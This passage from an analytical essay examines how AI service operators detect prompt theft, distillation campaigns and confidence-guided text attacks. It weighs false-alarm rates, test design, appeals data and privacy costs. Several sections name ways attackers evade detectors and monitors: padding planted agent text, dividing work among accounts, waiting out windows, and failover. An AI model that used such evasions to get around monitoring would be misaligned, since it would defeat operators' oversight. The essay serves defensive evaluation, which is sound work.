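Researchers sometimes define the false alarm rate differently. Erbacher found papers that define it as the share of harmless cases flagged, the share of alarms that are false, or the share of attacks missed. For the rule in the opening example, these definitions give 1%, 99% and 10%.

Even with one definition of a false positive, rates can't be compared directly if they use different units. The false-positive rate of AdvGuard, a prompt-theft detector, is per query. Liu and colleagues report theirs per window of 1,500 queries, and Khilar reports the share of harmless weeks with an alarm. To compare these rates, an operator has to convert them into the number of false alarms each detector would raise on the same traffic.

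Suppose a service receives 1,500,000 harmless queries a week, which is 1,000 windows of 1,500. The per-query rate in this table is invented, and the others are the rates that Liu and colleagues and Khilar measured:

| Unit | False-positive rate | Expected false alarms per week |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.1% | 1,500 |
| Window of 1,500 queries | 0.3% | 3 |
| Week | 1.8% | 0.018, or about one a year |

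The detector with the highest false-alarm percentage raises the fewest false alarms because the percentages are measured over different units. If alarms were independent, the formula for chance matches in a long history would also give the chance of at least one alarm in a window or a week. At 0.1% per query, 78% of harmless windows would contain at least one flagged query, and at 0.3% per window, 95% of harmless weeks would contain at least one flagged window. To raise an alarm in only 1% of harmless weeks, the window detector would need a rate of about 0.001% per window.

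In practice, false alarms tend to cluster. A big news story might trigger alarms in dozens of windows one week and none the next, so fewer weeks would contain an alarm than the formula predicts. The expected number of alarms in the table is a safer figure for planning staffing levels because it doesn't assume that alarms are independent.

The alarms also take different amounts of work to review. A reviewer can read a flagged query in a moment, but a flagged window contains 1,500 queries, and a weekly alarm from Khilar's detector points to a group of accounts.

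When a rule flags accounts, the operator has to allow for how many queries each account sends. Suppose a harmless user sends 30 queries a week and a single flagged query is enough to flag the account. To keep the false-positive rate per account at the 0.009% needed for even odds in the opening example, the rate per query would have to be about 0.0003%, or three in a million. It would have to be even lower for a company that sends thousands of queries a week.

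A weekly false-alarm rate applies only to the population tested. Khilar measured the 1.8% rate on groups of at most 252 accounts. A service with 1,000,000 accounts could test them in 4,000 groups of 250, but at 1.8% it would get about 72 false alarms a week. Dividing the accounts could also hide a campaign. When Khilar split the population so finely that each group contained one hostile account, every detector failed in all 352 tests.

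A single result can mix two units. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that reads a model's internal activity while the model works as an agent. The paper reports that the detector catches 93.1% of harmful chunks when set to flag at most 5% of harmless traces. A trace is the record of a whole session, and a chunk is one request, action or explanation within it. If a trace had 20 chunks and false alarms were independent, a 5% false alarm rate per trace would be about 0.26% per chunk. In that case, someone who read both figures as rates per chunk would overestimate the false alarm rate about twentyfold.

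### A test procedure

Since nobody has published a test of the three rules together, an operator would have to run one before relying on them. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Replay past logs through the rules and record the alarms without acting on them.
2. Use whole past weeks to set the thresholds.
3. Fix every setting, then run the rules once on later weeks.
4. Include harmless users who are known to look like attackers, and report their results separately.
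5. Insert simulated attacks, and count the queries that each one sends before an alarm.
6. Repeat the test with attackers who know the rules.

Replaying old logs harms no customers, but the logs don't come with correct labels, so an alarm might be a real attack that nobody noticed. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) recommends checking labels by hand where possible, for example by investigating false positives or a random sample. Erbacher also argues that researchers should study false alarms as closely as real detections. In the combined example, an operator who studied the false alarms would discover that most of the flagged accounts belonged to calibration testers.

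### Calibrating on whole weeks

Choosing a threshold from whole weeks preserves the similarities among harmless users, such as students who had the same homework or employees who used the same template. Making artificial weeks by drawing accounts at random from the entire log separates these users, so the artificial weeks look less coordinated than real ones. Khilar found that thresholds calculated from such artificial weeks raised too many false alarms on real traffic.

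Thresholds also go out of date. Khilar set thresholds once, using data from early weeks, and they raised alarms in 12% of later harmless weeks instead of the intended 1%. Recalculating them from recent weeks helps, but an attacker who increases activity slowly can then influence the new thresholds.

The number of weeks also limits how much a test can establish. In one of Khilar's tests, two detectors raised no false alarms in 960 windows of traffic, but those windows came from only 24 weeks. When a test of n independent units has no false alarms, the highest false-positive rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is:

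1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This formula gives 0.3% for 960 independent windows but about 12% for 24 weeks. Windows from the same week share the same news and school holidays, so Khilar uses the larger figure. By the same formula, an operator would need 299 weeks (nearly six years) without a false alarm to show that the weekly rate was below 1%.

Rates per account are easier to test because a large service has many accounts. If about 33,000 independent harmless accounts produced no false alarms, that would be enough to show a false-alarm rate below 0.009%. Accounts that belong to the same company or class are not independent, however, so the test would need more accounts.

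### Keeping later weeks separate

A rule adjusted until it works on a set of logs will usually do well on those logs. Arp and colleagues examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of ten common mistakes in every one. These mistakes include choosing thresholds on the test data and letting information from the future influence a detector's settings.

Khilar's detectors performed much worse when tested on later weeks than in the weeks used to develop them. The main detector caught 21% of campaigns padded with ordinary queries in the development weeks and none in the later weeks. A more complicated detector fell from about 40% to zero. Khilar also wrote down 184 predictions before running the experiments, and 74 of them were wrong, which is a good argument for recording what a rule should do before testing it.

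### Choosing harmless look-alikes

The choice of harmless sessions can change a test's result as much as the choice of attacks. The detector with an AUC of 0.879 flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of harmless sessions chosen because they were hard to distinguish from attacks. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 11.7% if the rest were ordinary and 3.9% if the rest were the difficult ones.

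For the three rules, the look-alikes should include people who edit prompts for a living, story writers, calibration testers, robustness testers, and companies that run batch jobs or benchmarks. These groups are the most likely sources of false alarms, so the test needs to include them, but a test made up entirely of them would exaggerate the false alarm rate. If the operator measures each group separately, anyone can recalculate the overall rate for a service with a different mix of users.

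### Counting the queries before an alarm

Recall alone doesn't show whether an alarm comes in time to stop an attack. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan and colleagues define time to detect as the number of queries observed before their classifier triggers a response. The average time to detect can mislead, because attacks that the rule never catches have no value to include. For attacks on text, the share caught within 10, 25 and 50 queries would be more informative.

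The delay also depends on how the operator limits false alarms. A small false-positive rate adds up over time, and Khilar found that about a quarter of the time, harmless traffic set off an alarm within 16 weeks. Khilar then tried a stricter method that accumulates evidence and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. With this method, the main detector typically caught an undisguised maths campaign in the third week instead of the first. By then, a small model trained on the collected answers would have gained 12.7 percentage points on a maths test, compared with 8.8 after the first week.

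### Testing against attackers who know the rules

Attackers will change their behaviour once they learn how a rule works, so tests on old attacks probably overstate how well the rule will perform. Only one of the 11 evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined included attackers who adapted to the detector.

A small change to an attack can be enough to evade a detector. Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the text an attacker plants for an agent to read, and recall for the detector with an AUC of 0.879 fell from 77% to 3%. They did not check whether the longer text would still hijack the agent. A test of the three rules should check this too, because evading detection does not harm the operator if the change also makes the attack fail.

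Simulated attackers should try the evasions from earlier sections, such as asking for comparisons instead of confidence, resubmitting the original text between edits, waiting for the time window to pass and dividing the work among accounts. For each evasion, the operator should record how often the attack still succeeds and how many extra queries, hours or accounts it needs.

Counting alarms can also make a rule look more effective than it is. In one of Khilar's tests, a campaign with 50 accounts sent its most distinctive queries from only five of them. The main detector still raised an alarm 92% of the time, but it flagged none of the other 45 accounts. An operator who banned the flagged accounts would have left most of the campaign running.

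## False alarms and how to respond to a flag

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the operator responds to the flag. On the invented service with 1,000,000 accounts, a rule flagged 9,999 harmless accounts and 90 attackers, or about 111 harmless accounts per attacker. If the operator delayed every flagged account by a minute, innocent users would lose a little under two hours in total for each attacker flagged. If the operator suspended every flagged account for three days, innocent users would lose 333 days per attacker. The delay is probably acceptable, but the suspension almost certainly isn't.

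Three invented users, all harmless, make the costs easier to compare:

- A researcher wants to know whether a model's stated confidence is accurate. The test has 500 questions in ten wordings each, or 5,000 queries, and every query asks for a confidence value.
- A company sorts 20,000 customer messages overnight with one fixed template, which also asks for a confidence value.
- A developer tries 40 versions of one prompt in an afternoon.

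The researcher triggers the near-duplicate and confidence-request rules, and may trigger the falling-confidence rule if some later wordings happen to lower the confidence values. The company triggers the confidence-request rule, and also the near-duplicate rule if the operator compares whole prompts, including the template. The developer triggers only the near-duplicate rule.

### Recording the flag and doing nothing else

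If the operator only logs the flag, a 51-query attack runs to its end, and the operator can at best find the account afterwards. The three innocent users notice nothing, and the operator can undo the false flags by deleting their log entries.

A false alarm becomes harder to undo if old flags count towards later penalties. A developer who refines prompts every working day could collect five flags a week, which might look like persistent abuse to someone who sees only the total. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* lists past or repeat violations among the factors that influence its enforcement decisions. That is reasonable for confirmed violations, but unreviewed flags are only suspicions, so an operator could let them expire after a few weeks.

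### Slowing the account

Suppose the operator limits a flagged account to one query a minute, and that automated users would otherwise send one query a second:

| User | Queries | Normal time | Time when slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker altering a film review | 51 | Under a minute | 51 minutes |
| Developer | 40 | An afternoon | An afternoon |
| Researcher | 5,000 | 1.4 hours | 3.5 days |
| Company | 20,000 | 5.6 hours | 14 days |

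The attacker loses less than an hour while the company loses two weeks, because slowing an account mainly hurts people who send a lot of queries, and attacks on text don't need many. A limit of one query a minute might not hurt a distillation campaign either, since it still allows 1,440 queries a day. The accounts that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba averaged only about 850 each on the busiest day of their campaign.

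The operator could instead slow only further versions of the same text. For example, the wait could start at one minute after the tenth version and double each time, so the 20th version could come no sooner than 17 hours after the tenth. This would stop most confidence-guided attacks. It would not affect the researcher, who never sends more than ten wordings of a question, or the company, as long as the operator ignores the template when comparing queries. But it would halt the developer's work for the afternoon. The operator can lift the limit at any time, but the developer would not get back the hours already lost.

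### Slowing accounts as a test

Khilar proposes using slowdowns to find out whether one organisation controls apparently separate accounts. The provider picks a suspicious group of accounts and decides at random, for each of 12 weeks, whether to slow the group. It also watches 50 other accounts whose traffic resembles the group's. If their volume rises when the provider slows the group, the work has probably moved to them, which suggests that the same organisation controls both.

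Because the provider chose the schedule at random, it can calculate how often chance alone would produce such a pattern. There are 2¹² − 2 = 4,094 possible schedules with at least one slow week and one normal week. If 20 of them would show a difference at least as large as the one observed, the probability is 20/4,094, or about 0.5%. News stories and school holidays can't distort this calculation, because they didn't affect the schedule.

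In simulations on WildChat traffic, the test raised one false alarm in 120 runs without a campaign, at a 1% threshold. It detected every campaign that had about half its accounts in the slowed group and moved its work to the others. Campaigns that abandoned the slowed work lost 40% of their throughput.

However, the test also fired in 82% to 98% of runs with a harmless team of 20 accounts that used automatic failover, software that moves work to another account when one slows down. Companies install it to keep their products running. If the company in the example had several accounts and failover, it would probably fail the test. By then, its accounts would have run slowly for about half of a three-month period. Khilar also estimates that the provider would slow about 16 to 42 legitimate accounts for every campaign it detected.

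Khilar tried a gentler version in a toy simulation. Each answer ended with one of four follow-up suggestions, chosen at random, and the test looked for accounts that used suggestions shown to other accounts. This did not slow users down, but the detection rate was exactly the same for a campaign as for a harmless team that shared its answers. Both tests can detect that accounts share work, but colleagues also share work.

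### Returning coarser confidence values

An operator could round the confidence values it returns to flagged accounts and leave them exact for everyone else. In the film-review attack, confidence in "positive" fell from 0.87 to 0.67 and then to 0.22. Rounded to the nearest 0.25, the attacker would see 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25. The first swap would appear to change nothing, so the attacker would drop it. Rounding would probably slow the attack rather than stop it, because the second swap might still have worked alone and an attacker could switch to a method that needs only labels.

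Rounding is easy when the service returns log-probabilities or a separate confidence field. It is harder when the model writes its confidence into an ordinary answer, because the operator would have to edit the answer or instruct the model to be vague.

The researcher would be harmed most. Suppose the model is 90% confident on a set of questions and gets 90% of them right, so its calibration error on that set is zero. Rounding turns 0.90 into 1.00, and the researcher measures an error of 0.10 that doesn't exist. If the operator hasn't disclosed the rounding, the researcher may publish that result, and removing the flag later won't correct the publication.

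The company might send every message with a confidence below 0.80 to its staff. If rounding changes a message's confidence from 0.85 to 0.75, staff receive that message unnecessarily. The rounding doesn't affect the developer, who never asks for confidence.

Telling users about the rounding would prevent the false research result, but it would also reveal to an attacker that a rule had flagged their queries. The attacker can probably work this out anyway from the values, which are all multiples of 0.25, so disclosure seems the better choice.

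### Asking for verification

To pass a verification check, an attacker must give up some anonymity or obtain someone else's identity or account. This is harder for an attacker who needs thousands of accounts than for one who needs a single account for 51 queries and might have to pass the check only once.

In February 2026, Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Honest calibration researchers and young companies testing models probably use these routes too. The measure may well be justified, but it also burdens honest users whose normal work already resembles an attack.

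Verification can also go wrong. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said they lost their Claude accounts after identity checks. Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the reason. According to OpenAI's help page on warnings and suspensions, an account can become unusable if its owner doesn't complete a required identity or age check.

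A successful check shows who someone is, or perhaps only that they control a phone number, but not why they sent 40 versions of a prompt. An operator could ask for evidence of purpose instead, such as a university's approval of the research or a description of the company's product. This would help the researcher and the company more than a developer working alone, who may have nothing official to show.

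### Human review

When the rules can't distinguish legitimate use from an attack, a person can often do so by reading the queries. The company's case should take a minute or two to review, since the log contains thousands of different customer messages. The developer edits the instructions, whereas an attacker usually edits the text that the model has to judge.

The researcher's case is harder, but the order of the queries helps. An attacker bases each new wording on the one with the lowest confidence so far, whereas the researcher could have written all ten before sending the first. If the later wordings don't build on the successful earlier ones, the series is probably not a search. A reviewer still couldn't clear a robustness tester this way, because the tester is also searching for a wrong answer.

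Khilar recommends human review before enforcement. At the false-alarm rate Khilar measured, one of the campaign detectors would flag about 160 harmless accounts a week on a service with 100,000 accounts. Reviewing them would take staff about 13 hours at 12 accounts an hour.

If the account stays open during the review, an innocent user loses only some privacy, because the reviewer reads their queries. The reviewer can then clear the flag and record an exemption, so that a company doesn't have to explain the same overnight job every week. The exemption should cover the activity the reviewer saw, not everything the account does later.

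A reviewer can also ask the user for an explanation, but an unconfirmed case described in KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026) suggests this can go badly. On 24 November 2026, an anonymous poster on the forum Hacker News wrote that Anthropic had accused their company of distillation and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The poster said the company trained no models and suspected that its automated benchmarks, which ran after every change to its AI settings, had caused the accusation. The poster did not publish Anthropic's message, and Anthropic had not commented publicly two days later.

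The case is at least plausible because benchmark runs closely resemble distillation. Several forum users suggested that someone might have stolen the company's API key, the password that its programs use. In that case, the rules would have correctly flagged the queries, but the customer would not have sent them. Anthropic has described a market in stolen access, with many keys coming from customers who accidentally published them.

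KIberblick recommends using separate keys for production, tests and benchmarks, and keeping records of what each process sends. A company with such records could answer an accusation quickly, whereas 24 hours is very little time to reconstruct them. With separate keys, an operator could also restrict a benchmark without affecting the company's product.

### Blocking a query or a group

When an operator blocks a query, both attackers and honest users lose an answer. An attacker may also lose the feedback needed to choose the next edit to the query. If the service explains the refusal, an honest user can resend the query or get help.

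Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by about 90% to 99%. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that the classifiers have a false-positive rate below 0.1%, but that Anthropic may charge for legitimate requests the classifiers block.

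If that rate is a share of requests and mistakes are independent, the classifiers would wrongly block fewer than 20 of the company's 20,000 messages on an average night. But the company's requests all share a template, so the classifiers might pass nearly all on most nights and occasionally block the whole batch. The company would then have 20,000 unsorted messages and might be billed for them. The operator could at least refund any charge.

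Blocking a whole group of similar queries can stop an attacker who keeps rewording the same request, but it also means that a mistake affects other users. Once a language model classifies a group as harmful, the monitor that Sabolić and colleagues tested refuses every later query added to that group, including harmless ones.

If the researcher's questions come from a public benchmark and the operator wrongly blocks the whole set, other researchers who use the benchmark would also get refusals, though they did nothing to trigger a flag. Most would probably assume that the model was overcautious. Since they would have no suspension to appeal, the operator might not hear about the mistake for weeks.

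Blocking only the flagged account would avoid this, but it would do little against an attacker with many accounts. If the operator needs a wider block, it should expire unless a reviewer renews it. The operator should also sample the refused queries, because few affected users will report the problem.

### Suspending the account

Suspension is the response that most harms an innocent user, and it may do little to stop a large campaign. Anthropic says that the proxy networks used by distillers have no single point of failure, and that when it bans one account, a new one replaces it. The company in the example would look guilty if it opened a new account after a ban. Its product stops working for its customers while it is suspended, and the researcher may have to abandon a half-finished experiment if the provider withdraws the model before the appeal succeeds.

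A mistaken ban does more damage when one account controls many services. On 28 November 2026, a developer named Noah posted that Google had banned his account while he was completing an identity check for Antigravity, its coding application. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google restored the account within a day and said that its anti-hijacking system had suspended it by mistake and that the suspension had nothing to do with AI use.

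Google also said that misuse of Gemini or Antigravity normally leads to a warning and then the loss of that service alone. This limit is sensible because someone whose prompts are wrongly flagged keeps their email. Google is expanding verification by text message so that more people can reverse a suspension themselves. Sharma points out that Noah had a viral post and the attention of a Google DeepMind employee, while most people have only an appeal form.

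Companies face a similar problem with shared accounts. A forum post titled *Anthropic bans orgs without warning* describes a ban that locked a company's administrators out of its usage and billing pages. The poster wondered whether conversations about fertiliser or GPS satellites had caused it and said Anthropic had not replied. The post is unverified, but an operator could easily avoid this harm by keeping billing and records accessible during a suspension. Anthropic already does something similar for individuals. According to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, people banned from its Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans for violating its usage policy can still log in to export their data or delete the account.

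Providers also suspend accounts by mistake because of technical faults. In June 2026, OpenAI said an issue had caused it to suspend some accounts incorrectly. It restored access and worked on the affected subscriptions and credits. Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026) dates the incident to 5 June and gives its length as 2 hours and 42 minutes.

Some users may have waited longer to get back in. In the OpenAI forum thread *Account Deactivated*, rvarella complained that OpenAI was rejecting appeals without explanation after a bug the week before, apparently the same one. A reply confirmed that a known issue had deactivated some accounts by mistake and told users who were still locked out to open a support ticket. An appeal reviewer who looks only for evidence of a violation could miss an error like this, so the reviewer also needs to know why the system suspended the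 account.

### Published rules and appeals

OpenAI's help page describes a series of steps from warnings to temporary suspensions and permanent account closure. A warning doesn't restrict an account by itself, but further violations may lead to restrictions. Users can appeal each step, but an appeal doesn't guarantee that OpenAI will restore the account.

Possible reasons for a warning include "abnormal usage that raises compliance concerns". That phrase could worry all three innocent users, since 5,000 similar questions or 20,000 messages in a night might count as abnormal. The page doesn't define abnormal usage by number of queries or type of repetition. A provider has good reason to keep exact thresholds secret, because attackers would stay just below them, but it could still tell customers that automated tests and batch jobs can trigger reviews.

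Anthropic publishes totals for bans and appeals. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), it banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and received 35,000 appeals. The table gives the figures for the next two half-years, from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) and Anthropic's July update of the same page:

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
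| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned bans as a share of all bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Bans rose about eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. This could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or that it became more willing to correct them. The shares are approximate because some appeals may concern bans from an earlier period.

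The 0.37% figure leaves out some mistaken bans from early 2026, because some innocent people don't appeal and some appeals fail when they should succeed. If bans without an appeal were wrong as often as those Anthropic reviewed, there would be about 1.2 million mistakes. That is probably far too high, since someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. The true number is very uncertain, and Anthropic's totals combine bans for suspicious query patterns with bans for other reasons, such as using Claude from an unsupported country.

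Social networks and other online platforms reverse a larger share of contested decisions. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports almost 50 million reversals under the EU's law on online platforms. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) puts the total number of contested decisions at 165 million, so users won about 30% of the time. Many of these decisions concerned a single post or its visibility, so this rate is a poor benchmark for account bans.

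AI providers are also hard to compare. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that its figures for suspensions of service include warnings, whereas Anthropic reports banned accounts. The letter also describes users' rights to complain internally and to seek an out-of-court settlement. It covers services including ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer forum, but not the API, which the researcher and the company would probably use.

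An outside reviewer needs to see the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says that in the vast majority of disputes over account suspensions, online platforms were unable or unwilling to provide the content needed for an independent review. A dispute over a query pattern would be harder to review, because the reviewer would need every query in the series, the similarity scores and the rule. If the provider had deleted the queries, nobody could check whether the researcher's wordings formed a search.

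### The privacy cost of query histories

Stateful rules require the operator to store some information about earlier queries, and users tell language models about their health, work and families. The operator's staff could read a stored history, an attacker could steal it, and a court could order the operator to hand it over.

OpenAI's figures show that the legal risk is real, though small for any one user. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of users' accounts and disclosed data in 62 cases, covering 84 accounts. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 content requests for the first half of 2026, nearly twice as many, along with 620 requests for other account data and 28 emergency requests. These figures don't show whether any of the data came from abuse monitoring, but an operator that keeps queries longer to detect attacks has more data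 to disclose.

How much query history the provider must keep depends on the rule. A rule that counts near-duplicates within an hour needs only an hour of queries. Khilar's rolling method needs 12 weeks, because it compares each week with the four before it and sets the threshold from the previous eight weeks, each of which also needs four earlier weeks. The provider could keep a weekly numerical summary of each account instead of the text, but a reviewer would then have less to read if the account holder appealed.

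Storing embeddings instead of text reduces the exposure but doesn't remove it. Someone with the stored list and the same embedding model could embed a guess, such as a question about a particular illness, and check whether it is close to a stored query. Short hashes reveal less about meaning, but someone can still test guesses against them unless the operator mixes a secret value into each hash. The simplest protection is to delete the data once the rule no longer needs it.

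Some business customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider deletes their queries and answers after processing them. A hospital that uses the service to triage patients' symptoms might insist on one. The confidence-request rule can still run on such an account because it needs only the current query, but the other two rules need a history that the agreement may forbid the provider to keep.

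The provider could keep hashes or counts in temporary memory for an hour, if the contract allows it. It could also have the customer run the rules on its own logs and report serious cases. Both options would weaken the cross-account searches described earlier, and an attacker who obtained a zero-retention account would be hard to catch. The provider might therefore vet zero-retention customers more carefully before agreeing to delete their data, instead of monitoring them afterwards.

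### What a shared detector can leak

A detector that compares queries across accounts can reveal one user's activity to another, even if nobody reads the stored history. Khilar warns that pooling all users' queries can create side channels, which are indirect ways of learning private information from a system's behaviour, and cites *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024).

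Suppose a detector blocks any query that closely resembles one from another account. A journalist who suspects that a law firm is preparing a particular merger could send a likely question about it. If the service refused the question, the journalist would learn that someone else had probably asked something similar. The refusal wouldn't identify that person, but there may be few people with a reason to ask about that merger.

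Requiring ten matches would reduce the leak but not eliminate it. A user who knows that the rule normally fires on the 11th version of a text, and sees it fire on the tenth, can infer that another account has probably sent a similar query. Searching only within each account prevents this leak but misses attacks spread over several accounts.

How much information leaks also depends on how the operator responds to a flag. An immediate refusal gives the person who sent the query a clear signal, and a sudden slowdown or a rounded confidence value gives a weaker one. A silent log entry gives none, and a human review that ends days later reveals much less about which query triggered it. Operators that search across accounts therefore have both privacy and fairness reasons to start with logging and review, and to block automatically only when a delay would do serious harm.
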